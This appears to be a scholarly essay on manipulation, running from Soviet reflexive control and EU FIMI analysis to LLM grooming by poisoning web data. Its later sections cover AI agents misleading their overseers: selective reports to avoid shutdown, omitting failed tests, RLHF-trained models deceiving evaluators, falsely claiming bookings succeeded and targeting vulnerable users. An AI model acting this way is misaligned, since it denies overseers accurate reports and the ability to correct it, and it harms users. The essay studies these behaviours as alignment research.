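Soviet theorists also developed a more exact idea called reflexive control. Vladimir Lefebvre defined it as a process in which one enemy "transmits the reasons or bases for making decisions" to another (quoted in Thomas 2004, *Russia's Reflexive Control Theory and the Military*). Chotikul (1986) explains in *The Soviet Theory of Reflexive Control in Historical and Psychocultural Perspective* that the opponent receives grounds from which he can logically derive a decision. He makes the decision himself, but the other side has chosen it in advance.

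The controlling side first studies how its opponent makes decisions, including how he sees the situation, what he wants and what doctrine he follows. It looks for a weak point in his "filter", the term Russian military writers use for the concepts and experience by which a commander separates true information from false. It then supplies information that will lead the opponent, reasoning in his usual way, to the intended choice. *Reflexive Control* (de Goeij, 2023) describes the result in terms of decision theory, as a change in how the opponent perceives his "utility sets", or roughly what his options are worth to him.

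One technique on a Russian list that Thomas reproduces is to leave an encircled enemy a way out. The enemy commander might see the open road, conclude that withdrawing will save his troops, and give up a position he would otherwise have defended to the end. The road really is open, and his reasoning may be sound.

Both sides can try this, so one Russian author, Colonel Leonenko, ranked sides by their "degree of reflex". A side that ignores its opponent's behaviour has degree zero. A side has degree one if it models its opponent but assumes that the opponent isn't modelling it in return. It has degree two if it takes into account that its opponent has degree one, and so on. The side with the higher degree has the better chance of winning.

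Reflexive control is a problem for the view that manipulation bypasses reason, because it depends on the target's reasoning. It would fail against a commander who chose his moves by tossing a coin. It fits better with Renzo's view that manipulators exploit a person's capacity to act on reasons. Reflexive control doesn't always require falsehoods. SOFREP, a military news site, quotes Lefebvre, who wrote in a 1984 monograph that predetermining an adversary's decision sometimes requires sending him true information. Gorin made much the same point about manipulators in general, who use good reasons when these work best.

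However, Russian writers also apply the term to methods that work differently. Major General Ionov's list includes the open road, but also ultimatums, threats of sanctions and limited military strikes, and most philosophers would call at least some of these coercion. Chotikul describes a "destructive" type that paralyses the opponent's decision-making instead of steering it. Only the core idea, in which the opponent reasons his way to a decision someone else has prepared, is clearly distinct from both force and ordinary lying.

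It is also hard to establish from outside that reflexive control has taken place. Thomas reports that some Russians regard the Strategic Defense Initiative, the American missile defence programme of the 1980s, as a classic example because, they say, the United States used it to lead the Soviet Union to exhaust its economy trying to keep up. But the Soviet Union could have overspent in response even if the United States never planned it, so showing reflexive control would require evidence that American officials intended that response.

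### From messages to behaviour

Social media companies can't check the truth of every post, but they can often see that a hundred accounts with invented owners are posting the same thing within minutes of one another. In 2018, Facebook popularised the term "coordinated inauthentic behaviour" for networks of this kind. The EEAS, the EU's diplomatic service, defines it as organised and deliberate efforts to mislead audiences by using multiple fake or inauthentic accounts.

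The behaviour must be both coordinated and inauthentic. Football fans who agree to post the same slogan at kick-off don't meet the definition, because they aren't pretending to be anyone else. Neither does a woman who writes under a false name to hide from her employer, because she is acting alone. The definition doesn't require the posts to be false.

Camille François, who studies online influence campaigns, proposed in 2019 that investigators separate three things: manipulative actors, deceptive behaviour and harmful content. The distinction is useful because one can occur without the others. For example, someone who reposts a forged letter believing it is real spreads harmful content, but isn't a manipulative actor and hasn't behaved deceptively.

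The EEAS makes a similar division when it plans responses, matching different measures to an operation's organisers, the digital infrastructure they use and the content they publish. EU sanctions restrict the organisers and their suppliers. Platforms can remove fake accounts under their own rules, as TikTok did in September 2025 when it disrupted more than 13,000 inauthentic accounts active around the Moldovan elections. Authorities can order content to be removed only if it is illegal.

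### The European definition, clause by clause

The EU's term "foreign information manipulation and interference" (FIMI) covers both who acts and how they behave. In its March 2026 glossary, the EEAS defines FIMI as "a mostly non-illegal pattern of behaviour" that threatens or could harm "values, procedures and political processes". The activity is "manipulative in character", intentional and coordinated. The actors may be state or non-state actors or their proxies, inside or outside their own territory.

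Most FIMI activity is lawful, although some operations involve crimes such as fraud, illegal financing or hacking. Juurvee explains that the law is of limited use because, while courts can convict a spy caught with classified documents, spreading the Kremlin's talking points is not a crime in a democracy, especially when done out of conviction. An analyst therefore can't identify FIMI by looking for broken laws.

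The definition focuses on a "pattern of behaviour" rather than individual statements. It doesn't mention falsehood, so an operation made up entirely of accurate stories could meet it.

The definition only requires that harm be possible, so an analyst doesn't have to prove that anyone changed their mind or their vote. This makes it easier to apply while an operation is under way. But EEAS doesn't specify whose values and processes count. Taken literally, the definition would also count a foreign campaign that undermined confidence in a dictator's rigged election as a threat to a political process.

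The requirement that the behaviour be intentional and coordinated excludes the retired teacher, although her post might still turn up in an investigation of the people who forged the letter. The clause about actors excludes hardly anyone. The word "foreign" appears in the concept's name but not in its definition, so a political party that secretly ran fake accounts in its own country could satisfy every clause.

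"Manipulative in character" is the least informative part of the definition, because EEAS doesn't define "manipulative". Other entries in the glossary give some indication of what makes FIMI manipulative. One describes the tactics and techniques of threat actors as ways of manipulating the information environment "with the intention to deceive". Another defines an incident as an action that threat actors carry out "with the intent to deceive". If this is what "manipulative" means, the EU's view is close to Goodin's view that manipulation is always deceptive, except that for the EU the intention to deceive is enough, even if nobody is deceived.

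This reading does not easily cover what EEAS calls "transnational information suppression". China, for example, uses legal, economic and psychological pressure to silence critics abroad, and EEAS considers this a key concern in detecting Chinese FIMI. Suppose a journalist in Europe drops a story because officials have threatened her parents in China. The officials have pressured her without deceiving her. In some cases they may also be deceiving her readers, who see a debate without the critics and may think that few critics exist. But if only the deception of readers counts, the journalist is just a means of manipulating other people, and what the officials did to her is left out. Nagging and emotional blackmail raise a similar difficulty for philosophers who define manipulation as trickery.

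### How analysts apply it

An investigation starts with individual pieces of content and works towards the people responsible for them. EEAS calls these pieces, such as texts, recordings and videos, "observables". An example would be a video on X that accuses Moldova's president of corruption and carries the logo of a real broadcaster that did not make it.

The analyst then works out what the operators are doing. EEAS borrows the terms "tactics, techniques and procedures" from security work. A tactic is an operational goal, such as showing the video to as many people as possible. A technique is an action that serves this goal, such as copying the broadcaster's logo or having a second group of accounts share the first group's posts. A procedure is a specific combination of techniques, and it may be distinctive enough to point to one operator.

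The observables and techniques together make up an incident if threat actors carried it out for specific objectives and meant to deceive. EEAS treats procedures as an indication of intent, so its judgement of intent is an inference from behaviour. It records each incident in a standard cybersecurity data format so that other organisations can compare it with their own cases. Several related incidents with a common objective form a campaign.

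The analyst also compares the incident with earlier ones. One group of accounts posting fake broadcaster videos and another spreading them matches a known pattern called Operation Overload. EEAS calls such a pattern an "information manipulation set", meaning behaviours, tools and resources that analysts presume to come from the same threat actor, even if they don't know who that is. EEAS (2026) reports that it has agreed to use this framework with VIGINUM, the French agency that monitors foreign digital interference, partly to make the thresholds for attribution clearer.

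Attribution, or identifying the actor responsible, comes last and often doesn't happen. EEAS can name the operators of Doppelgänger, which imitates outlets such as *Der Spiegel* and *Le Point*, as the Social Design Agency and Struktura, two organisations under EU sanctions. It describes Operation Overload only as aligned with Russia. According to EEAS's *Dismantling the Foreign Information Manipulation and Interference (FIMI) house of cards* (2026), EEAS introduced its basic method in 2023 and, in its third annual report, added a tool for connecting channels to the states behind them.

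Analysts who link incidents by shared infrastructure can also wrongly attribute them to the same sponsor. EEAS found a network of fake accounts on X that promoted both Operation Overload, which is aligned with Russia, and Spamouflage, which is aligned with China. It thinks the network most likely works for whoever pays.

### What EEAS counted in 2025

The EEAS recorded 540 incidents in 2025, involving about 10,500 social media channels and websites and some 43,000 observables. It attributed 29% to Russia and 6% to China. It did not attribute the other 65%, although they showed signs of coordination with Russian or Chinese infrastructure. Ukraine was the target in 112 incidents, France in 107, Moldova in 94 and Germany in 71.

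Operators used AI tools to produce or distribute content in 147 incidents, or 27% of the total, compared with 41 in 2024. They used the tools to write and translate articles, clone voices and make videos that impersonate real people.

EEAS warns that its data are a selective sample that may not be representative, and that it doesn't monitor all regions or languages. It found 88% of the recorded activity on X, which it attributes partly to easier access to X's data, since most major platforms restrict what researchers can see. The figures therefore partly reflect where analysts were able to look. They support the claim that operators now use AI routinely, but they can't show what share of all such activity worldwide involves AI, or what share Russia and China are responsible for.

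### When the target is a language model

Some operators may be trying to influence AI systems as well as people. "LLM grooming" means flooding the internet with material so that large language models, the systems behind chatbots, will absorb and repeat it. EEAS reports that Portal Kombat, a Russia-aligned network also known as Pravda, is suspected of doing this. The network poses as a news aggregator and publishes around 10,000 articles a day, mostly low-quality and in many languages, across 101 websites.

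This could work in two ways. Developers train models on text from the web, so a claim that appears on thousands of pages may end up in the training data. Many chatbots also search the web before they answer, and may summarise one of the network's articles. In either case, a person who asks about the war in Ukraine could get a Russian government claim in a neutral tone from a tool they trust, and might never see the website it came from.

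The operators target a model directly here, but presumably to influence the people who use it. A model may have no beliefs, so philosophers can dispute whether it can be deceived, but its users certainly have beliefs. The chatbot's role is a little like that of a confidential contact who passes on a message without knowing whom it serves. Thomas had already written in 2004 that reflexive control could work against computer-based decision-making as well as human minds.

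The EU's definition easily covers LLM grooming, because it doesn't specify who or what the target must be. Measuring whether the grooming works is harder. Analysts often judge an operation by how many people view and share its posts, but a site written for web crawlers doesn't need human readers. Portal Kombat could therefore succeed even with low traffic, though its huge output doesn't show that it has. So far, it is only suspected of targeting AI systems.

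### Case B: the accurate news site

Case B, the accurate but one-sided news site that a foreign government secretly runs, would be an active measure on all the definitions above. Under the State Department's distinction, the same stories would be propaganda if the government published them under its own name. The site is not coordinated inauthentic behaviour as EEAS defines it, since that requires multiple fake accounts and this is a single website. The operation would meet that definition if the government also set up a network of fake reader accounts to share the articles.

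Whether it is reflexive control depends on what the government is trying to achieve. If it wants voters to reject a particular defence treaty, and selects stories that will lead them to that conclusion by their own reasoning, the case fits the definition well. If it only wants to spread discontent, there is no predetermined decision for voters to reach.

Case B also appears to be FIMI. The site's work is a sustained pattern, a state directs it through a front company, and it could affect the country's political processes. The remaining question is whether the work is "manipulative in character". If that means intent to deceive, the concealed ownership is the best evidence, since the site appears independent and its owners do nothing to correct that impression. EEAS lists undisclosed links to a state among the kinds of misleading origin that can justify action by platforms.

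If the site put the government's name at the top of every page and changed nothing else, the verdict would be much less clear. The selection of stories would be just as one-sided, and EEAS recognises "distorting", or reframing existing information, as a technique. But governments often present one-sided accounts openly, and it would be hard to show that this one meant to deceive anybody. So the security verdict on case B seems to depend mainly on the hidden sponsor. A philosopher who defines manipulation as making people attend to the wrong things might object to both versions of the site.

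### Objections

Domestic actors use the same methods. Parties, companies and wealthy individuals can buy fake accounts or secretly fund websites. If case B involved a local billionaire instead of a foreign government, readers would be misled in the same way. One reply is that "foreign" marks a division of labour rather than a moral difference. The EEAS is a diplomatic service, and a country's own citizens have rights to take part in its politics that a foreign government does not. That is a reasonable basis for separate policies, but it also means FIMI is not a general definition of political manipulation. Foreign and domestic campaigns are also hard to separate in practice. In 2025, Meta disrupted two campaigns in Africa that local people were paid to run, probably by clients based in Russia.

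Another objection is that analysts apply these terms only to their opponents. Godson's testimony introduces active measures as something an authoritarian hierarchy does to its democratic adversaries. But the 1984 definition attached to it names no country and also covers American conduct. Godson acknowledges that from the late 1940s the United States and other democracies used covert measures to support friendly unions, media, intellectuals and parties abroad. He defends this as help for people under attack from well-funded Soviet forces. That may justify the policy, but it doesn't make the activity different in kind. An analyst could consistently call both sides' operations active measures and think that only one side was in the right.

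The EU also tries to influence foreign audiences. In 2025 the EEAS ran communication campaigns about Ukraine and helped arrange visits there for journalists from Africa and Brazil to report on the war first-hand. Its defenders can point out that it publishes an account of this work, whereas the government in case B conceals its role. This is a good answer if concealment makes influence manipulative, but less convincing if selection matters too, since the organisers of a press trip choose what the visitors see.

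The EU's definition of FIMI is neutral on this point, but its definition of an incident is not. An incident requires a "threat actor", which EEAS defines as someone who poses a security risk through malicious activity, and people rarely describe their own government that way. Every incident in the 2025 figures was either attributed to Russia or China or showed signs of a connection with their infrastructure. This doesn't rule out such operations by other states, because EEAS may not have been looking for them.

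Counting incidents also doesn't measure their effects. OSW (2017), a Polish research centre, noted a lack of tools for measuring how well active measures work, and considered the operations' secrecy the main obstacle to analysing them. EEAS reports that most operations attract little genuine engagement. Operation Overload produced more than 700 videos in 2025, but almost nobody shared them except accounts already tied to the operation. Of the sets EEAS tracked, only Storm-1516 entered real public debate, partly by paying influencers.

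One reply is that the definition requires only potential harm, and that failed attempts are worth recording, as police record attempted burglaries. Records of failures also helped analysts see that operators who had targeted Moldova's election were turning to Armenia's. These points justify counting incidents to track what operators do, but they don't justify treating a rise in incidents as a rise in influence over voters. Even engagement is a poor measure of influence, because people share things they already believe.

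The most serious worry is that officials could use the label against dissent. Someone who opposes sanctions on Russia may have reached that view independently, but their posts will look much like a paid agent's. Juurvee writes that without access to Russian files or defectors, counter-intelligence officers can hardly tell agents of influence from confidential contacts, and that the line between confidential contacts and mere sympathisers is even more blurred. There are precedents for abuse. Godson, who wants a stronger response to Russia, says Senator Joseph McCarthy exploited and exaggerated the Soviet danger in the 1950s. According to the EEAS, Russian authorities have used laws on "foreign agents", extremism and treason against more than 1,000 people and organisations.

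Defenders reply that FIMI is about behaviour, not opinion. A critic of sanctions who posts under her own name uses no deceptive techniques, so on this definition she isn't engaged in FIMI. This protects sincere critics, but it depends on how carefully analysts classify channels. EEAS mapped about 3,000 of the most active channels and classed 86% of them (91% elsewhere in the same report) as "state-aligned", meaning it had not attributed them to any state. It still describes these channels as covert assets. Many probably are, since they appeared repeatedly in incidents alongside known Russian outlets, but so could a sincere activist who often reposts Russian material. To tell the two apart, an analyst would need evidence about who runs the account, which is usually missing for an unattributed channel.

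## Why an AI system may steer the people who oversee it

Alignment researchers know the source of the influence they study, an AI system, whereas security analysts often can't establish who is behind an influence operation. The targets who matter most to alignment researchers are the few people who can evaluate, correct, retrain or shut down that system. It is harder to establish why a system would steer those people, and whether any has done so.

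*Position* (Jha, Svarc and Bagiński, 2026) distinguishes three aims that researchers call "alignment": making AI systems do their tasks reliably, keeping them from worsening social problems, and preventing very capable systems from taking control. Researchers with the second aim worry mostly about manipulation of the public, for example by recommender systems. Those with the third aim focus on manipulation of overseers, because they expect that a capable system whose objective differs from what people want would have an incentive to hide the difference until nobody could interfere.

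### Why overseers are a special case

Developers rarely specify a complex goal correctly the first time, so they rely on noticing mistakes and fixing them. Each fix depends on a person looking at what the system did and deciding that something is wrong. If the system controls what that person concludes, a working off switch may go unused, and people may make only the changes the system favours. Being correctable therefore means little if the system manipulates the people who correct it. Manipulating overseers also makes them less able to fix other problems, such as the manipulation of customers, which they could otherwise discover and correct by retraining the system.

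This is why non-manipulation is part of corrigibility. Soares and colleagues call an agent corrigible if it tolerates or assists many forms of outside correction, and they set four minimum requirements:

1. It tolerates, and preferably assists, its programmers' attempts to alter it or turn it off.
2. It does not attempt to manipulate or deceive them.
3. It tends to repair safety measures that break, such as a shutdown button, or at least tells the programmers.
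4. It preserves their ability to correct or shut it down, including in any new systems it builds.

A related research proposal, MIRI's *Corrigibility in AI systems*, describes corrigible agents as having "no incentives to manipulate, resist, or deceive their operators". A system that stood to gain by misleading its operators would not meet this description, even if it never found a way to do so.

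Soares and colleagues care about a system's incentives because a penalty for deceiving or manipulating people can leave the incentive to do so in place. If the system still gains from its programmers holding a false belief, the penalty gives it a reason to look for ways of producing that belief that the definition of deception or manipulation doesn't cover. They compare such a penalty to fixing a toaster that burns bread by adding a cooling element to compete with the heating coil. If they are right, gaps in a definition matter more here than in moral philosophy, because a system under pressure to influence its overseers would tend to end up in exactly the cases the definition misses.

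### The incentive in numbers

Suppose an AI agent must report on its work to a reviewer who can shut it down. The agent's goal makes continued operation worth 10 and shutdown worth 0. An honest report brings a 50% chance of shutdown, so it is worth 5. A selective report cuts the chance of shutdown to 10% but takes extra work, which lowers its value by 0.5, so it is worth 90% of 10, minus 0.5, or 8.5. An agent that picks the more valuable option will send the selective report.

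Soares and colleagues point out that almost any goal creates this incentive, because a system usually achieves more of its goal if it keeps running. The agent doesn't need to fear shutdown or value its own survival. The 10 could stand for the number of invoices it expects to process.

One way to remove the agent's incentive to mislead is to give it a reward of 10 on shutdown as well. The honest report is then worth 10 whatever the reviewer decides. The selective report is worth 9.5, because it still reduces the reward by 0.5 and no longer gains anything.

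The compensation for shutdown has to be about right, however. If it is too large, the agent gains by provoking its own shutdown. The table adds an alarming report, which also reduces the agent's reward by 0.5 but makes the work look so bad that the chance of shutdown rises to 90%.

| Value of shutdown | Honest report | Selective report | Alarming report |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5 | 8.5 | 0.5 |
| 10 | 10 | 9.5 | 9.5 |
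| 20 | 15 | 10.5 | 18.5 |

In this example, honesty is the best of the three options only if shutdown is worth between 8.75 and 11.25. Soares and colleagues prove that, for manipulative actions of this kind, too low a value rewards preventing shutdown and too high a value rewards causing it. They add that the less utility the system loses by manipulating, the more exactly the value of shutdown must be set. If the misleading reports lowered its utility by only 0.05, the safe range would shrink to between 9.875 and 10.125. This is worrying because capable systems would presumably find it easy to write a persuasive report.

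In *Shutdown-seeking AI*, Goldstein (2024) defends building systems whose goal is to shut down. Such a system would press its own off button if it could reach it, and if it worked out how to escape control, it would shut down instead of harming anyone. Goldstein argues that it is not so serious a problem that a system without access to the button might manipulate people into pressing it, as with the alarming report.

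### What equal payment leaves unsolved

A fixed payment of 10 stops working as soon as the value of continuing changes. If the agent wins a lottery and can use the money for its goal, continuing might be worth 50, and it again has a reason to avoid shutdown. Stuart Armstrong's technique of "utility indifference" therefore adjusts the payment. If someone presses the button, the agent receives its ordinary value for shutting down plus a correction:

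*correction = expected value if nobody presses the button − expected value of shutting down if somebody does*

With this correction, the agent expects the same total whether or not anyone presses the button, and it won't give up even a little of that total to change the probability of a press. Soares and colleagues prove this but also show that it isn't enough.

One problem is that the agent has no reason to keep the shutdown button useful. The paper gives the example of an agent writing software to control heavy machinery on a building site. Making the machines stop when someone presses the button would take a little extra work. The agent won't do that work, however bad it would be for the machines to keep running, because the correction compensates it for any loss on shutdown.

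A stranger problem is that the agent acts as if nobody will ever press the shutdown button. Suppose it will get 10 if a fair coin lands heads and nothing if it lands tails. Watching the toss is worth 5. If the agent builds an arm that presses the button whenever the coin lands tails, the button will stay unpressed only after heads. Because the agent assumes the button stays unpressed, it calculates that building the arm is worth 10. It therefore has an incentive to "manage the news" by arranging its own shutdown after bad luck. The same reasoning can bring back the incentive to manipulate people. If the agent knew that its programmers would shut it down after something it rated as very good news, it would have a reason to make them less likely to do so.

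Carey and Everitt identify a problem more relevant to reports, which is that an indifferent agent has no incentive to make sure its overseer gives the right instruction. In the example, the agent chose the honest report because the selective one took more effort to write. If describing a failed test subtracted 0.1 from a report's value and leaving it out subtracted nothing, the honest report would be worth 9.9 and the incomplete one 10. The agent would leave out the failure to save effort, and the reviewer would be as badly informed as before. According to Carey and Everitt, a later method, causal indifference, encourages an agent to prepare for shutdown and to avoid building systems that resist shutdown, but not to inform the human properly.

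Their 2023 review found no algorithm that gave systems an incentive to accept correction across plausible toy examples. *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* (Nayebi, 2026) explains part of the difficulty. It proves that no single reward can satisfy all five of Soares and colleagues' formal requirements for the shutdown problem across situations where an agent can shut down, can tamper with its own reward, and can reach outcomes that people consider catastrophic but the reward counts as good. Nayebi instead proposes five separate objectives, ranked so that safety always outweighs the task. In order, they are deferring to the human, keeping the off switch working, telling the truth, avoiding irreversible effects, and doing the task. Nayebi proves that an agent with these objectives behaves corrigibly in a one-round model, and that the probability of a violation stays bounded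 over many rounds.

This is progress on the shutdown problem, but it doesn't obviously deal with selective reports. An agent gets full marks on the truthfulness objective if every sentence it writes is true, so the report in case C would get full marks for accurately describing twelve passed tests, even though it omits the failed one. Nayebi's proof that people benefit also assumes that the overseer shuts the agent down whenever that is the better choice given the information they have. A reviewer who doesn't know about the failed test can meet that standard and still approve faulty software.

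### Training on approval

In the shutdown example, the agent is assumed to compare the consequences of its reports. An agent can also come to manipulate people without making that comparison, in cases that don't involve an off switch.

Developers commonly train language models by reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). People judge a sample of the model's outputs, a second model learns to predict their judgements, and training then adjusts the first model to get higher predicted scores. The causes run in a chain:

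*output → evaluator's belief about the output → approval → reward*

Evaluators who try to approve only good work must rely on their own judgment of what is good, so they don't penalize the model for mistakes they miss.

*Agent Incentives* (Everitt, Carey and colleagues, 2021) presents a method for analysing such chains. It starts with a causal influence diagram, in which arrows show what affects what, and marks the system's decision and the quantity it maximises. The analyst picks a variable and asks whether that quantity would change if the system could choose its influence on the variable separately from its other effects. If it would under every optimal way of behaving, the system has an "instrumental control incentive" on the variable. The paper proves that a diagram allows such an incentive exactly when a path of arrows runs from the decision, through the variable, to the quantity maximised.

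"Agent Incentives: A Causal Perspective" gives the example of a system that recommends posts to maximise clicks. The posts affect the user's opinions, which affect what the user clicks, so the system may have an incentive to change those opinions. For instance, it may be easier to predict what an emotional user will click on. The designers can remove this incentive by rewarding the system for the clicks that a separate model predicts from the user's original preferences. Changing the user's opinions then no longer increases the system's reward, but the system still has a reason to recommend posts the user would like.

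In RLHF, the path from the model's answer to its reward runs through the evaluator's belief. This doesn't show that the model will mislead anyone, because a good answer also earns approval by changing what the evaluator believes, and the diagram doesn't distinguish informing someone from fooling them. The diagram also doesn't show how strong an incentive is, as Everitt and colleagues acknowledge. The fix for the recommender is hard to apply here because the reward reflects the quality of the work only through the evaluator's belief. Removing that link would remove the incentive to mislead, but also the feedback the model needs to learn to do good work.

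An AI system can learn to steer its overseers without intending to. Suppose a model's reports sometimes mention failed tests and sometimes omit them, by chance. If reviewers approve 60% of the reports that mention failures and 80% of those that don't, training on those approvals will make omissions more common. This could happen even if the model had no information about the reviewers. Those later omissions may or may not be intentional in any sense.

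Ratings from ordinary users create the same problem. *Causal Machine Learning* (2022) uses the term "feedback tampering" for influencing the users who train a reward model. *REALab* (2020) argues that a system can influence any feedback mechanism that trains it, and gives the example of a personal assistant that makes its user dependent on addictive games. The user's preferences become easier to predict and satisfy, so the ratings go up. The assistant has changed what the user wants, but unlike the reviewer in case C, the user may have no false beliefs about the assistant's work.

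Evaluators are at particular risk of forming false beliefs when they see only part of what the system did. *When Your AIs Deceive You* proves that deception is one of two ways improperly used RLHF can fail under these conditions.

### Do trained models mislead their evaluators?

Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) tested this on people in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*. They trained one small language model to answer questions about long passages and another to write programs. In the first task, the model chose between two answers and argued for its choice. Thirty-five experienced readers had three minutes to judge each answer, with the passage in front of them. In the second task, ten students with programming experience had ten minutes to judge each program and could run it on their own test cases. The evaluators earned more for correct judgements and didn't know whether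 the model had produced an output before or after RLHF.

For the questions, the researchers tried a "general" reward based on people's preferences between chatbot answers and a "task-specific" reward based on people's judgements of similar arguments. For programming, they rewarded programs that passed the two easiest tests, to imitate the simple checks evaluators tended to make.

| Task and reward | Rise in approval | Evaluators' error rate, before and after | Wrong outputs accepted, before and after |
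|---|---|---|---|
| Questions, general | 9.4 points | 40.8%, 48.2% | 46.7%, 70.2% |
| Questions, task-specific | 6.0 points | 42.9%, 58.5% | 41.0%, 65.1% |
| Programming | 14.3 points | 31.3%, 45.7% | 29.6%, 47.9% |

Approval rose in all three settings, but the outputs were hardly more correct than before. An error rate of 58.5% is worse than chance, since guessing between two answers would be wrong half the time. Evaluators made more mistakes on the programs written after RLHF even though they spent slightly longer on them (558 seconds on average, against 540), so laziness doesn't explain the result. Some wrong answers came with invented evidence, and others with real quotations chosen to support them, much as the editors in case B choose accurate stories.

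When Wen and colleagues instead rewarded a model for actual correctness, its answers improved, and its wrong answers misled people far less often. This suggests that the problem was what the reward measured, not reinforcement learning itself.

Wen and colleagues presented their training as standard practice, but Chandna, Fluri and Carroll (2026) examined the code and disagreed in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*. During training, the code cut passages that averaged about 5,000 tokens (words or parts of words) to fewer than 500. In about 86–88% of cases, the remaining text didn't contain enough information to answer the question. The model that supplied the reward was not given the passage. As a result, the model being trained usually couldn't work out the right answer, and the reward model could reward it only for sounding right.

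Chandna and colleagues repeated the training with the general reward, a newer model and the full passages. Accuracy rose from 49% to 72%, compared with a final accuracy of about 50% in the original experiment. When they cut the passages short again but kept their other changes, the model learned little beyond guessing, although its accuracy no longer fell as its reward rose. They didn't rerun the task-specific or programming experiments or repeat the study with human evaluators, but they found that the original code also cut off about a third of the programming problems.

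The original researchers replied, in *Do language models really learn to mislead humans via RLHF*, that popular training software commonly cuts long texts. They said they had withheld the passage from the reward model on purpose, because people with limited time can't check long articles. But their own evaluators had the passage for three minutes, which gave them much more to check answers against than the reward model had.

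The 2024 study's finding that evaluators accepted more wrong outputs still stands, but the criticism undermines the claim that standard training would have the same effect. The experiment shows that a model can learn to mislead when it has no honest way to earn approval. The more important case for oversight is one where the model knows the answer and the evaluator can't check it. Neither experiment isolates that case, because in each, the model and its judge either both had the passage or both lacked it.

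Chandna and colleagues say the incentive has already led to misleading behaviour in commercial systems trained on user feedback, which they distinguish from feedback by paid annotators.

### Targeting the users who are easiest to influence

In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) repeatedly trained a small, safety-trained language model on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. Other language models played the users in conversations that covered personal problems, bookings, advice about risky choices, and politics.

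The model learned harmful behaviour within a few rounds of training. In the booking conversations, the booking tool failed, but the user couldn't see this and tended to give a poor rating if the model mentioned the failure. The model learned to say the booking had succeeded or to suggest that the trip was a bad idea. In the conversations about personal problems, it learned to encourage habits such as drug use in users who wanted encouragement.

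Real users would probably not all reward such advice, so the researchers also tried a population in which only 2% did. The model learned to recognise these users from background information about them. It gave them harmful advice and behaved properly with nearly everyone else. Standard tests for flattery and toxic language showed no difference from the original model, presumably because the tests rarely included the cues that triggered the behaviour.

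Countermeasures gave mixed results. Adding safety examples improved the model's scores on the standard tests but did little to reduce the harm, even when the examples made up as much as 75% of the training data. Filtering out harmful conversations often helped, but in the booking task the model stopped falsely claiming success and instead discouraged users from booking, which is harder to detect.

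The study's main weakness is that all its users were simulated. They followed instructions about what to reward, and their background descriptions made the susceptible ones fairly easy to recognise, although the researchers report that the effect didn't depend on calling them gullible. The results show that a model trained this way can learn to find and exploit a vulnerable minority, but not how large that minority is or how often commercial training produces the same behaviour.

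The study also suggests that ordinary users can act as overseers. Someone who clicks a thumbs-up button probably doesn't think of themselves as supervising an AI system, but if the developer trains on those clicks, that person helps to decide how the system will behave. Users may also be easier to target than professional evaluators. Williams and colleagues point out that a model usually has no information about the paid annotator who will judge it, so it can learn only tactics that work on annotators in general. Users reveal a great deal about themselves in conversation, which a model could use to tailor its tactics to them.

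One recent proposal is to tell the model during training how easily its evaluator is swayed. *Evaluation-Conditioned Training* (2026) tests this by having a model judge whether a user's answers to one-digit sums are correct. The model earns 1 point for rejecting a wrong answer and between 0.5 and 1.5 points for accepting one, depending on how suggestible the evaluator is, which a label tells the model. The researchers then give the model a label it never saw in training, for an evaluator who isn't suggestible at all. They hope the model has learned to flatter only when the label indicates that flattery earns more points, and so will answer honestly. The researchers can set the level of suggestibility themselves in this experiment, but developers who use real evaluators would first have to find out how suggestible those people are, and the evaluators may not know either.

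### Case C: the missing test

There are at least three possible reasons why the agent in case C left the failed test out of its report. It may have worked out that mentioning the failure could get it taken off the job. Leaving the failure out for that reason would clearly violate corrigibility's second requirement, not to attempt to manipulate its programmers, if the reviewer counts as one of them. Or earlier reviewers may have approved more of its reports when they contained no bad news, so that training made such reports a habit. In that case there was an incentive to influence the reviewer, but it is less clear that the agent attempted to. Or the agent may have left the failure out only to avoid writing an extra sentence, like the indifferent agent that won't accept a penalty of 0.1 to describe a failure.

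In all three cases, the reviewer is equally misinformed and can protect herself by having the test software send her its results directly, so that she no longer relies only on the agent's report. If the agent's reward also depended on those results, the agent would gain much less by leaving out the failure.

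## Attempts to define manipulation of an overseer exactly

Sending test results straight to the reviewer protects her against one omission. To train a system not to manipulate its overseers at all, or to test whether it does, developers need a definition that a program or an evaluator can apply. The definition must also be exact, because a system that gains from influencing its overseers may find tactics the definition leaves out. Alignment researchers have proposed several conditions and formulas, but so far each fails on some fairly simple case.

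### Paying to avoid shutdown

The formal condition that Soares and colleagues wrote down in 2015 compares an action with some default action that the agent could have taken instead. It picks out an action as manipulative when both of these hold:

- *value of the default > value of the action*, if nobody presses the shutdown button
- *chance of a press after the default > chance of a press after the action*

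An action meets this condition if it makes the agent do worse at its ordinary task and makes shutdown less likely. The selective report in the earlier example does both, lowering the value of continuing from 10 to 9.5 and the chance of shutdown from 50% to 10%. A mirror-image condition covers actions that make shutdown more likely, such as the alarming report.

This condition doesn't refer to the programmers' beliefs or reasoning, so an analyst can apply it without knowing either. For the same reason, it doesn't distinguish misleading a programmer from physically blocking the button, and Soares and colleagues mean it to cover both.

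They also say that the condition is neither necessary nor sufficient for manipulation. Suppose an agent puts extra effort into making sure that a new subsystem will obey shutdown commands. The agent gives something up to do this, and programmers who notice may become less inclined to shut it down. The agent has then met both parts of the condition by doing what the programmers would want.

The condition also misses manipulation that requires no sacrifice from the agent. In case C, leaving out the failed test may save the agent from writing a sentence. The first inequality is then reversed, so the omission doesn't count as manipulation, however much it affects the reviewer's decision. Utility indifference can therefore remove the incentive for every action that meets the condition and still leave an agent with reasons to manipulate its programmers.

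Soares and colleagues were trying to prove that a badly chosen reward for shutdown encourages manipulation, not to define manipulation. For that proof, they needed only one kind of manipulative action that the reward encourages. The condition would become a problem if developers used it as a training penalty or a safety test.

### The philosophers' categories, adapted

Kenton, Everitt and colleagues (2021), in *Alignment of Language Agents*, start from the philosophical accounts of manipulation. They consider AI systems that act only by producing text, and describe such an agent's communication as manipulative if:

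1. a person registers something from the agent;
2. the person responds in a way that benefits the agent; and
3. the response results from bypassed deliberation, from a faulty mental state, or from pressure, meaning a cost that the agent imposes for not doing what it says.

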